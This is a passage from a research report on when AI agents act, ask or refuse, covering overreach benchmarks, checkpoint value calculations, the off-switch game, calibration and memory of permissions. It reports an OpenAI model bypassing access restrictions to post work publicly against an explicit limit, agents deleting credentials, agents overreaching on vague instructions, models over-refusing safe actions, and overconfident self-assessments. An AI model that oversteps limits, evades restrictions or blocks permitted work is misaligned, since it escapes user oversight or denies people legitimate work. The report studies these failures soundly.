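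A model that asks less often doesn't necessarily act more often, since a run can also end with an explanation or a refusal. On the 29 scenarios where Pochampally could check the tool calls in detail, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was less cautious when it acted than when it judged what to do. It had judged that it should act in 45.5% of trials, but it called the tool in 81.4% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 and the three GPT-5.6 models asked less, but they called the tool slightly less often than their judgements implied.

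Models do much better when someone tells them the rule. Pochampally gave three models written policies, such as one that allows an agent to reschedule a meeting if every attendee is an employee, unless the meeting is in a protected slot. Accuracy, averaged over cases where the model should act and cases where it should ask, was between 97.3% and 100%. In all six errors, the model asked when it should have acted. The three models also made the right decision at all 17 points adapted from a test of retail agents. In a separate study of five model families, users refused permission in 268 runs, and no model went ahead with the refused action.

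Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found a similar effect in agents doing real work on files. They ran Claude Code with three models on 76 tasks, once with a statement of what the user had authorized and once without it. Depending on the model, the agent overreached in 0% to 3.9% of runs with the statement and in 15.8% to 21.1% without it. The size of this effect is uncertain because they picked these tasks by hand. For one model, GLM-4.6, the difference shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6 in a larger set of tasks that also varied at random in other ways.

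These were all short tasks, and keeping to a rule may be harder for an agent during a long one. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI told one model to report a result only in Slack, a workplace chat application. The model instead followed the public instructions for submitting results to the benchmark it was working on. It spent about an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access and then posted its work on GitHub, a public site for code. It treated a web page's instructions as if they outranked OpenAI's explicit limit.

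### How often agents overreach

Zhang and colleagues developed 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. For each task they wrote down what the user asked for, what counted as finishing, and which actions would be overreach. The agent could always complete the task without overreaching, but nothing blocked the overreaching actions. A simulated user answered any questions the agent asked.

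Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses, for 6,864 runs in total. Agents overreached in 19.2% of them. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations, and more reasoning made almost no difference overall. The tasks come from known failures, so the rate is probably lower on ordinary tasks. But the researchers counted only the actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed other overreach.

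In matched tasks, agents overreached more often under ordinary pressures (23.5% of runs) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). They overreached almost as often when it would do direct harm (17.9%) as when it would not (20.8%), and that difference could be due to chance.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied how agents respond to vague instructions. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each of 69 operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches. The versions varied in how clearly they stated the intended action, how precisely they identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained system or a shared one. The agents ran with confirmations turned off.

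Agents acted on the wrong target or did more than necessary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, depending on the agent and model. Among runs in which the agent took any action, the range was 55.8% to 67.8%, although the abstract gives these higher figures as a share of all runs. How clearly the instruction identified the target mattered most. Of the runs with an action, 67.9% were fully correct when the instruction named the target exactly, but only 8.6% were when it could have meant several things, because the agents picked a plausible candidate and went ahead.

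The agents acted almost as often when the stakes were higher, in 64.0% of runs on shared or production systems compared with 65.5% on contained ones. They asked more often as the target became less clear. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question, such as which branch the user means, whereas danger alone gives it nothing specific to ask about. If that is right, agents are better at noticing that they lack a fact than that they lack permission. But they may notice a missing fact and still not ask for it. In Pochampally's judging test, which gave the models the option to request the missing fact, all ten recognised that it was missing in every one of 600 trials. Ji and colleagues' agents, which used older and mostly smaller models, often guessed.

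Agents seem to overreach less in runs where they ask the user. Zhang and colleagues found an overreach rate of 14.0% in runs where the agent consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% in the rest. The agents chose when to ask, so some of this difference may reflect the kinds of task that prompt questions. The simulated user also refused every proposal to overreach, which a real user might not do.

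The harness may matter as well, although the evidence conflicts. Qu and colleagues ran 500 tasks in four coding agents. In one task, the agent had to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and an old file with the only copy of a company's production credentials. Three of the four agents deleted the credentials. Overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that tends to ask before it continues. OpenHands still completed slightly more tasks than the others. But Zhang and colleagues tested three harnesses, including OpenHands, and found average rates within two points of each other. OpenHands' advantage may therefore depend on its configuration or on the tasks.

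### Why agents ask too much and too little

An agent can also stop when it has all the permission it needs. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) contains 106 workplace scenarios, many based on public incidents, in which a model decides whether an action should proceed or wait for a person. Across 30 combinations of models and settings, the models stopped 28.1% of the actions that should have proceeded and allowed 1.0% of those that should have waited.

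Most of the unnecessary stops came in scenarios that looked dangerous but weren't. In one, an agent has a single debt notice to send, and signed checks confirm the legal basis, the person's records and the procedure. Twenty-four of the 30 combinations stopped it anyway. All 30 correctly stopped the dangerous version, in which the agent is about to send 12,400 notices using a method that a legal review has found unlawful. In another safe scenario, every combination held up a credit increase even though the fairness checks were complete.

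The rate falls to 19.4% if 17 scenarios in which the test software added its own warning are excluded, and rises to 41.1% if the majority view of three outside raters replaces Serdar and Mertayak's labels of what should proceed. The direction of the errors stays the same in both cases. The instructions may have contributed, since they required the model to involve a person when an action was external, destructive, sensitive or costly, and sending a debt notice is at least external.

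These results look like the opposite of Zhang and colleagues', perhaps because the models were doing different jobs. Serdar and Mertayak's models reviewed a described action, and stopping it had no downside for them, whereas Zhang and colleagues' agents had a task to complete, and asking a question would delay it. In Pochampally's comparison of judging and acting, too, the same models asked less once they had work to do. Training may reinforce both the tendency to act and the tendency to refuse. Ji and colleagues argue that rewarding models for completing tasks favours action over restraint, while Serdar and Mertayak cite earlier work in which agents trained to resist planted instructions began to refuse legitimate tool calls.

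The same model also makes both errors on the same test. GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act in 54.8% of the cases where Pochampally's students would have stopped, and it stopped in 19.4% of those where they would have acted. Making it more cautious in general would reduce the first number and increase the second. The right balance depends on how disruptive an interruption is and how much harm a mistake does. To reduce both errors, the model has to get better at telling the cases apart, or the user has to tell it more about what she allows, through a written rule or permissions that the agent remembers.

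## When asking is worth the interruption

Someone has to decide which of an agent's actions need approval. Requiring it for every database query will soon frustrate the analyst who has to approve them, while never requiring it will eventually lead to the loss of a database table. The choice depends on a few quantities, and a short calculation shows how they combine.

### What a checkpoint is worth

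Let *p* be the chance that a proposed action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, and *B* the benefit of a good one. An agent that acts without asking produces, on average,

(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*.

With a checkpoint, the reviewer stops a harmful action with probability *d* but also refuses a good one with probability *f*, and every request costs *c* in time and attention. The average becomes

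(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* − *p*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*.

The difference between the two is the checkpoint's net value:

*pdL* − (1 − *p*)*fB* − *c*.

So a checkpoint is worthwhile if the losses it prevents exceed the benefits lost to mistaken refusals plus the burden of interrupting. The catch rate *d* combines the last three premises of the argument for checkpoints, from what the request shows to whether a refusal holds.

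Suppose an action is harmful one time in a hundred, *L* = 500, *B* = 20 and *c* = 1, and the reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of good actions. If the reviewer stops 90% of harmful actions, the checkpoint is worth 4.5 − 0.6 − 1, or about +2.9 per request. If the reviewer stops only 13.6%, the rate measured in people in one experiment described later, the checkpoint is worth about −0.9 per request, and the company would do better without it.

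| | Loss of 500 | Loss of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer stops 90% of harmful actions | +2.9 | +88.4 |
| Reviewer stops 13.6% of harmful actions | −0.9 | +12.0 |

When the loss is 10,000, asking even the weak reviewer is better than acting unasked. The table leaves out a third option, which is not to act at all. With the weak reviewer, the action still loses about 68 on average because most of the harmful cases get through, so forbidding it would be better than asking. With the strong reviewer, the same action gains about 8 on average, so the checkpoint makes it worth taking.

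Nobody at the company will know these numbers exactly, but rough estimates are often enough. With the other values unchanged, a checkpoint is worthwhile when the loss exceeds about 177 with the strong reviewer, or about 1,170 with the weak one. The potential loss from reading a log file is below both thresholds, while the loss from wrongly deleting a customer database is above both.

Reversibility lowers *L*. Suppose the company keeps a nightly backup of the sales table, restoring it costs 20, and the analyst notices nine in ten bad deletions. The average loss falls from 500 to 68, and the checkpoint is worth about −1 even with the strong reviewer. If she notices only half, the average loss is 260 and the checkpoint is worth having again. A backup can therefore replace a checkpoint only where someone notices the mistakes while the backup still exists.

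The formula treats each request separately, so it overstates the value of small requests. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) warns that routine interruptions train users to approve the most important alerts without checking them. If this is right, each extra prompt lowers *d* for all the others. Suppose the analyst reviews ten risky actions a day at a catch rate of 90%, and the company adds forty prompts about minor actions. If her catch rate on the original ten drops to 60%, the company loses 1.5 on each, or 15 a day. None of the forty new prompts looks harmful on its own, but together they must save more than 15 a day to be worth adding.

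### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The idea of weighing a question's value against the interruption it causes is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email and calendar program. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was low, asked her if it was in between, and opened the calendar and filled in an appointment if it was high.

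Horvitz derived the two dividing lines from expected utility. Each option has one value if the user wants the service and another if she doesn't, and the best option is the one with the highest average value, weighted by the probability that she wants it. Suppose acting is worth 1 if she wants the appointment and 0.4 if she doesn't, asking is worth 0.8 and 0.7, and doing nothing is worth 0.3 and 1. LookOut should then do nothing below a probability of 0.375, act above 0.6 and ask in between. If an unwanted appointment became harder to undo, so that acting wrongly was worth 0, the upper dividing line would move from 0.6 to about 0.78, and LookOut would ask more often even though it was no less certain of what she wanted.

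How much a question disrupts someone also depends on when it arrives. Horvitz found that users took longer to read long messages before they accepted help, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with those messages. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a study of when agents should seek clarification, cites experiments from 2004 and 2008 on people at work, which showed that badly timed interruptions harm the task and take time to recover from. A question disrupts the analyst little while she is reading the diagnosis, but an hour later, when she is in the middle of other work, the disruption may outweigh the benefit of the answer.

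Horvitz also suggested that software do less when it is uncertain. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week and let the user pick. An agent that filters out the doubtful sales rows instead of deleting them does much the same, and it may not need to ask.

### Why an uncertain agent gains by deferring

LookOut had no incentive to resist its user. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that pursues a goal has an incentive to let a person stop it. In the paper's model, a robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it, which is a single-step form of staged approval.

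Suppose the robot thinks an action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she judges perfectly, she allows the action only if it is good, which is worth 8 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 6 more than acting at once, even though the action was probably good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the person always chooses correctly and asking has no downside, waiting for her decision is never worse than the robot's best alternative. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly, because her decision gives the robot information it lacks. A robot that is certain how the action will turn out gains nothing by waiting.

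But if she wrongly approves and wrongly rejects actions at the same rate *e*, waiting is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 6*e*, or 8 − 14*e*. That is 6.6 at an error rate of 10%. At about 43% it falls to 2, the same as acting at once. If the interruption reduces the value of waiting by 1, waiting and acting at once are equally good at an error rate of about 36%.

However, reviewers with the same error rate can differ in an important way, which is the kind of mistakes they make. If a reviewer approves every good action but catches only 13.6% of the bad ones, waiting has a value of 2.8. This is slightly better than acting at once, but the gain is too small to justify interrupting them.

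The general result for a fallible person assumes that the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its gain from waiting is then

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π is the chance that she allows an action, given its true value to her, and π′ is how steeply that chance rises with the value. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The gain grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow her real interests. It shrinks with what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so giving the toddler an off switch would be a mistake.

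The result should worry designers, because a robot that is very sure of itself has a reason to bypass a person who errs even occasionally. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the robot learns a person's preferences from her signals. If she is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot that is too unsure of what people want will defer so often that it is of little use.

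Nobody builds a language model to maximize one person's utility, so the game doesn't predict how today's agents behave. But it gives another reason to put the approval gate in the harness, where the agent's confidence can't affect it.

### Confidence is not enough

Having the agent ask whenever its confidence falls below some threshold is simple, but it ignores the stakes. In the forecasting example, the agent might be 90% sure which of two similarly named tables the model trains on. A wrong guess wastes only a moment if the agent is reading the table, but if it is deleting rows, a wrong guess could do 500 times as much harm as an interruption, so a 10% chance of error easily justifies asking. A threshold of 85% would let the agent go ahead in both cases.

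*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that weighs the stakes when deciding whether to ask the user a question. The agent lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each question it could ask, it considers the possible answers, updates the probabilities and calculates how much better its final choice would be on average. It asks the question with the largest expected improvement if that improvement exceeds the penalty for asking, and otherwise acts. With the same penalty per question, the agent kept asking longer in a medical diagnosis task worth 10 points than in an animal-guessing game worth 1.

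Dong and colleagues compared this method with fixed numbers of questions and with confidence thresholds, giving those alternatives an advantage by using the best setting found for each task. The method matched or beat them in 18 of 20 conditions. On the mixed guessing task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best threshold was 0.9 when the penalty per question was low and 0.5 when it was 0.10, so a company that tuned its threshold for one kind of user would have the wrong one for another. The method lost at the two highest penalties. At a penalty of 0.20 per question, the agent still asked enough to finish at −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The calculation also applies the same penalty to the tenth question as to the first, so it leaves out approval fatigue.

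An earlier paper, *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), tried to make thresholds trustworthy instead. Its robots take spoken or written instructions, such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter and one is metal. The system, KnowNo, has a language model list possible next steps and score each one, then discards those below a cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

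The cut-off comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The researchers collected about 400 practice scenarios with known right answers and looked at how the model had scored those answers. They set the cut-off low enough that the right answer would stay on the list in a chosen share of new scenarios, such as 85%. This works even if the model's scores are poor, because a worse model leaves more options on the list, so the robot asks for help more often. In a kitchen task, GPT-3.5 needed help 86% of the time to reach the success rate that a better model reached with help 67% of the time. Overall, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

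The guarantee holds only if new scenarios resemble the practice ones and the person answers correctly. It also counts all failures equally, so a robot that succeeds 85% of the time could meet its target and still put the metal bowl in the microwave whenever that choice arises.

In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) removed the first condition. They measured how often an agent acts alone when help would have improved the result, and tried to keep that rate below a chosen limit with as few requests as possible. They proved that the best policy is to ask whenever help is likely enough to improve the result. An unsure agent may therefore have no reason to ask, if the person knows no more than it does.

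When an agent doesn't ask for help, it never finds out whether help would have been useful. The method therefore has the agent ask in a small, random share of the cases where it would normally go ahead, and uses what it learns to adjust the threshold for asking. In tests with three models on four kinds of task, versions that learned from this feedback nearly always made fewer requests than the models did when deciding for themselves, at the same rate of missed help. Versions that relied on the model's raw confidence were erratic and sometimes asked more often than the unaided model.

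The proven guarantee is weak for rare dangers. If the agent asks at random one time in ten, the formula allows the error rate to exceed its limit by more than 60 percentage points (at 95% confidence), even after 1,000 cases in which help would have mattered. If only one action in a hundred is harmful, reaching 1,000 such cases takes about 100,000 actions. The method did far better in the experiments, but the help there came from databases, stronger models and complete records rather than from a human analyst, who may be tired.

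An agent can also be unsure for different reasons, and only some of them call for a question. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents report two numbers at each step: their confidence in the action and their doubt about whether the request was complete. The harness requested clarification when the second number passed a threshold. The tests used simulated household tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail. Averaged across five models, this method scored 73% higher than a single confidence figure on a combined measure of asking when needed and only when needed. However, it deals only with missing facts and wouldn't detect missing permission.

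### How well agents know their own chances

The net-value formula also gives the confidence an agent needs before it can skip the question. Setting the net value to zero and solving for *p* gives

*p*\* = (*fB* + *c*) / (*dL* + *fB*).

With the strong reviewer and a loss of 500, the agent should act without asking only if the chance of harm is below about 0.36%, which means being at least 99.6% sure the action is harmless. With a loss of 10,000, it has to be 99.98% sure. With the weak reviewer and a loss of 500, 97.7% is enough, because asking is less useful.

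Agents' own estimates are far too imprecise for this. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents running on three models. A second agent on the same model then inspected each result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate (%) | Actual success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73 | 35 |
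| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61 | 27 |

Newer models have since replaced all three, and failing at a task isn't the same as doing harm. But an estimate that is off by 34 to 55 percentage points is too inaccurate to distinguish a 0.4% risk from a 4% one.

If an agent is always overconfident by the same amount, a company can correct for it by comparing past estimates with results, but estimates that are as high for failures as for successes are much harder to fix. Kaddour and colleagues found that the reviewing agent rated a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure only 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Estimates made before the work began distinguished the two slightly better with all three models, perhaps because a plausible-looking result raises an agent's estimate even when the work has failed, but the differences were too small to be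 sure of.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs lowered its overconfidence by up to 15 points. With GPT-5.2 Codex, confidence fell by about the same amount for good and bad work, so a simple correction based on past results would have done better. With the other two models, confidence fell more for bad work, which would be a real improvement, but the difference could be due to chance.

Other researchers look for better signals than the agent's own statement. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, estimates the chance of success from features of the agent's whole run. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) estimates it from the model's internal activity as it chooses each action. Both report more accurate estimates than earlier methods gave. Mammen and colleagues tested only small open models. Matsnev points out that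 companies using a commercial model through its developer's interface usually can't see its internal activity.

### Unfamiliar situations

Any correction based on past results assumes that future results will be similar. Suppose a company has checked its agent's confidence against a year of code changes and then gives the agent an account that can delete sales data. The record contains no deletions, so the company can learn little from it about how often the agent gets them wrong.

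Chen and colleagues trained a reviewing model to decide whether to let each action run, ask the user or refuse, then tested it on an email service it had not seen in training. On familiar services, it asked for approval of 5% of the actions it should have let through, and let through 5% of those it should have asked about. On the email service, these rates rose to 16.5% and 7.7%. Errors increased mainly on the side of caution, which prevents harm in the short run but adds to the prompts that wear reviewers down.

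A single adjustable threshold sets how sure this model must be before it lets an action run. For each tool, Chen and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest sum of the two error rates. The thresholds were 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database tool and 0.38 for a ticketing system. This order seems to match the tools' risks, but adding the rates together treats an unnecessary question about a password as being as bad as a leaked password. A company that weighted the errors by its own losses would probably want a stricter threshold for the password manager.

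### Losses that fall on other people

Everything so far assumes that the person who answers the agent's question also bears the loss. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model one person's interests and leave the case of a second person to future work. Horvitz likewise measures success by what the user wants, as do Dong and colleagues.

In the forecasting example, finance also uses the sales table. Suppose deleting the repeated rows is worth 20 to the analyst but causes finance a loss of 500, because it needs the raw import records for an audit. If the analyst judges perfectly by her own interests, she will approve the deletion. If *L* includes the loss to finance, as it should, her catch rate for this kind of harm is zero, and closer attention would not raise it. An agent that learned her preferences in detail would only become more certain that it should delete the rows.

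She may well care about finance, but she needs to know that finance uses the table. The agent can sometimes find this out by checking which accounts have read the table recently, and include the answer in its request. If other departments depend on the data, the request should go to whoever is responsible for the table. That person may take a day to reply, so *c* rises, but *d* is no longer zero. Some of the people affected will never be approvers. A customer can't refuse a wrongful debt notice in advance, so somebody at the company has to count the customer's loss when deciding which actions need approval.

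## What persistent memory carries from one turn to the next

Suppose the analyst approves the corrected deletion on Monday, then opens a new session on Friday and asks why the forecasts look wrong again. The agent may describe Monday's repair in detail, even though the model has retained nothing from that session. In *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou and colleagues call language models stateless generators because every call starts from a fresh context. Anything the model appears to remember is text that the harness puts back into the prompt. The fourth premise of the argument for checkpoints concerns whether Monday's decisions still bind the agent on Friday, and that depends on which text the harness restores and in what form.

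### Where the remembered text comes from

Within a session, the prompt contains the analyst's exact words. This is the most faithful kind of memory, but it doesn't last. Anthropic states that each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, so a new session on Friday contains nothing from Monday's conversation unless another mechanism supplies it.

Compaction can remove her words even before the session ends. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, describe how it works in nanobot, an open-source personal agent. When the prompt reaches about 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a model condenses the oldest turns into a notes file until the prompt falls below 10,000. The model chooses what to keep and may leave out a restriction. The agent then reads the whole file with every query.

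Anything that should outlast a session needs persistent memory, which is storage outside the context window. The simplest form is a text file that the harness loads at the start of each session. Claude Code loads instructions the user has written and notes Claude has made from the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic says Claude treats both as context, not enforced configuration. To block an action regardless of what the model decides, the user needs a hook, a small program that the harness runs before a tool call.

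Even a well-written instruction file works only if the harness delivers it. In *Memorix*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents nine tasks that each depended on one written rule, and ran each task four times. With the rules in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code followed eight of the nine every time. Every harness failed the ninth, which set priorities in ordinary language, in every run. When the researchers renamed the file AGENTS.md, which Claude Code ignored in their test, it never followed three of the eight rules it had followed before. Anthropic now says that Claude can read AGENTS.md files too. A rule file in a subfolder takes effect only when the agent opens something in that folder. If the analyst wrote "never delete from the sales table" in the folder with the training code, an agent that went straight to the database might never receive it.

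A searchable store can hold far more than a file. The system saves fragments of past sessions in a database, searches them when a new request arrives and adds the best matches to the prompt. The other fragments don't reach the model.

The saved state of a paused task, such as LangGraph keeps, restores only that run, including any proposal still waiting for an answer. It doesn't help on Friday, because Monday's run has finished and the new session starts another.

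### Retrieving, acting and writing back

*MemGPT* (2023) borrowed its approach to memory from operating systems. A computer can run programs larger than its working memory by moving data to and from disk, and MemGPT moves text in and out of the context window in the same way. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemGPT's three tiers of memory. The main context contains the text the model can currently see, recall storage contains all past messages, and archival storage contains documents and long-term knowledge. The model moves text between them by calling functions, for instance to search the archive. A user's message or a timer triggers these calls, and the model can make several before it replies.

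On Friday, the agent might search its memory for earlier trouble with the forecasts and retrieve Monday's note, which records a double import on nine dates and the removal of 30,412 rows with the analyst's approval. It would then check the import log first and find that the import ran twice again on Wednesday. It would report this to the analyst and write a new note, which next week's search may return along with Monday's.

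The cycle saves the agent from repeating its investigation, but it also passes on mistakes. If Monday's note had read "the analyst wants duplicates removed", the agent would have started Friday's work from that sentence instead of from what she said.

Current systems differ in what triggers the search. MemGPT, which later became the Letta platform according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), lets the model decide when to search. In the set-up that Li and colleagues tested, the memory system Mem0 searches with every message from the user and adds as many as ten results. Leaving the decision to the model creates a problem the survey calls memory blindness, in which the agent doesn't know that a critical fact is in storage. An agent with no hint that the analyst has forbidden something has little reason to look for the prohibition.

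*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 61,210 questions about long series of simulated conversations. When the researchers supplied the right memories, open-weight models answered 90.6% of the questions correctly on average, and proprietary models 91.2%. When the models had to build and search their own memory, the averages fell to 47.7% and 57.4%. Many of the errors seem to start when models save memories. In a separate test, the models recorded only 15% to 18% of the items that the human-checked answer key marked for saving. Even with a correct memory to search, they found less than 60% of the entries they needed.

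### Four kinds of content

Zhou and colleagues sort memory into the working state of the current task, records of past events, general knowledge, and information about particular users. These categories help engineers decide how long to keep something and how to search for it, but they don't determine what the agent may do. Separating task facts, user preferences, permissions and prohibitions is more useful for that.

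| Content | Example | If the note is lost | If the note is wrong or too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The import ran twice on nine dates | The agent investigates again | The agent proposes a repair for the wrong dates |
| Preference | The analyst likes short reports | She gets a long report | She gets reports that leave out what she needs |
| Permission | The agent may retrain the forecasting model without asking | The agent asks an unnecessary question | The agent does something she never allowed |
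| Prohibition | Nobody may change the table during finance's audit | The agent may change the table | The agent leaves useful work undone |

Forgetting a prohibition can lead to the loss of finance's records, while forgetting a permission only takes up a moment of the analyst's time. A memory that drops one note in ten at random therefore makes the agent less safe overall, even though every note is equally likely to be dropped. The risk is reversed for notes added by mistake, because an invented permission is dangerous and an invented prohibition is only a nuisance.

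The agent can also check some notes more easily than others. It can test a note about the double imports against the database, but it cannot find out what the analyst has allowed by querying the sales table. A mistaken note about her preferences is usually only irritating, but it can weaken a checkpoint. If the agent has noted that she likes short reports and so leaves out the count of affected rows by date, she will not have the evidence she needs to judge the deletion.

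Refusals are especially easy to record too narrowly. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners. One had refused several of Codex's requests during a debugging session, and Codex then stopped asking but kept working. He couldn't tell whether its new approach respected his refusals. The researchers distinguish between forbidding an agent to read a password file and forbidding anything that requires the password. If the analyst rejects a delete command and a note records only that exact command, the agent is still free to write another that removes the same rows.

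### What a stored permission needs

The memory entry "The user approved deleting duplicates on Monday" records an event. It is still true on Friday, but it doesn't authorize another deletion. The user approved one command after seeing which rows it would remove. Since then, more rows were imported on Wednesday, and finance may have started an audit. The entry gives the agent a good reason to propose the same kind of repair, but the user still has to decide whether to allow it.

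In a scenario from *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026), a language student tells an agent always to get her confirmation before it adds a review session to her calendar. When it later proposes a slot, she answers, "Go ahead with this one." If the agent saves this as "the user approved review sessions", the record omits that she approved only one session. It also contradicts her rule, which still applies to the next slot.

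A lasting permission has to record its scope, expiry and source, and it has to be revocable. The scope has to be narrow because people's answers depend on details. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people to decide what an imaginary future assistant could share with various tools. For travel tasks, they chose "always share" for 43.9% of the requests involving a calendar but only 17.8% of those involving a cloud drive, from which the assistant would retrieve documents such as passport scans. A permission like "May use my data to plan trips" would have been too broad for many of them. In the analyst's case, the scope might be the surplus copies in one table on nine listed dates, up to 30,412 rows.

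Her approval should also expire once the deletion has run, or at the end of the day if it hasn't. Expiry is easy to get wrong. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent that adjusts how often it consults its user. In the demonstration, a developer grants access to some files for the session, yet the agent reuses that access in the next session without asking. That access only covers reading, but the same behaviour with a delete permission would be a serious fault.

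The source shows whether the analyst or a colleague granted the permission, or the agent inferred it from something the analyst said. Without the source, nobody can check the note against what she said. Untrusted content, such as text on a web page, can also corrupt stored memory if the agent saves it as a fact or an instruction.

Revoking a permission is hard when copies of it exist in a summary, a notes file and a searchable store. If the analyst deletes one copy, the next search may return another. The harness should therefore keep the authoritative record of what the agent may do, so that a note in memory can't grant permission by itself. Hedwig partly works this way. A developer types rules in ordinary language, and Hedwig shows how it has interpreted each one before saving it. It turns "never write to files under config/prod/" into a hard constraint that the harness enforces, but treats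 advice about reusing existing code as guidance for the model. The developer can also revoke trust for one topic, such as changes to an API (the interface other programs use). Hedwig then asks about every such change, even if she has approved many before.

### Whether agents remember how much to ask

Users also differ in how involved they want to be, and they rarely state this explicitly. Li and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn it from their reactions. They built four simulated users from characters in two television comedies, changed the names so that models couldn't recognise them, and gave each user 14 preferences about how an assistant should behave. One preference is how much the agent may do before it asks. At the strictest setting, the agent needs approval for every draft, change to a record and message to someone else. At the middle setting, it can write drafts and make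 routine changes without asking, and at the loosest it acts first and reports afterwards. Other preferences cover things such as tone and the length of replies. A user could want one setting at work and another in private life.

The agent worked with each user through 99 sessions covering four simulated months. The users never named a setting and only reacted to what the agent did. Five times, something went wrong and a user changed one preference. At the end, the agent had to choose a setting for each preference in new situations. Li and colleagues repeated this with four models and four memory systems, and compared the results with those of agents that had no memory and agents that received the right answer. Random choice would have been right 45.2% of the time.

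| Memory | Right setting (%) | Right both at work and in private, where these differ (%) | Right both before and after a change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 | 21.8 | 11.2 |
| Search of raw messages | 49.9 | 20.8 | 15.0 |
| Mem0 | 50.0 | 22.2 | 14.2 |
| MemOS | 50.0 | 19.9 | 10.8 |
| Notes file | 59.2 | 14.4 | 25.4 |
| Agent receives the right setting | 99.0 | 99.5 | 98.3 |

The three systems that search a store did no better than having no memory. Li and colleagues checked what the model received before it made its choice, and found a relevant preference in only 7 of 334 cases with these systems, compared with 60 of 111 with the notes file. In two cases they traced in detail, every store contained the preference but the search hadn't returned it. One user had objected when the agent sent a reminder nobody had asked for. The search of raw messages returned the reminder but not the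 objection, and the agent chose to send unprompted messages again.

This weakness could affect permissions too. A search finds text that resembles the current request, so a search based on "why are the forecasts wrong again?" might not find "ask me before you delete anything". The notes file avoids this problem because the agent reads all of it. But in 26.9% of the cases where a user wanted different things at work and in private, the agent using the file applied one context's setting to both. For example, one user asked it in a personal session to handle one task at a time, and this went into the file as a general rule.

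The agent didn't always follow a preference, even when it had received and chosen the right one. In such cases, its behaviour matched the preference 60% of the time for the five hardest settings and 95% of the time for the others. Two of the five hardest settings told the agent to ask for missing information, but it mostly asked too little and guessed what it hadn't asked about.

These users were language models playing fictional characters, so real people might give clearer or more confusing signals. The agent also had to pick each setting from a menu, which at least prompted it to consider each one. Only a few of the 14 preferences concern approval, but with every memory system, the agent was less accurate on preferences that affect its actions than on those that affect its wording. An accuracy of 59% may be tolerable for tone, but it is far too low for deciding whether the agent may delete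 a table without asking.

### Learning from past approvals

Wu and colleagues tried to predict the user's decision directly. They gave a language model some of a person's earlier choices about sharing data, along with predictions based on people who had made similar choices. The model predicted 85.1% of the remaining decisions correctly. On the quarter of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time.

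The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because a system that always shared would have been right in 69% of these decisions. The more worrying errors are the 15.2% of refusals that the model predicted as consent. The test also left out the more than half of all answers in which people asked the assistant to check again next time, so the accuracy figures cover only the decisions that people were willing to automate.

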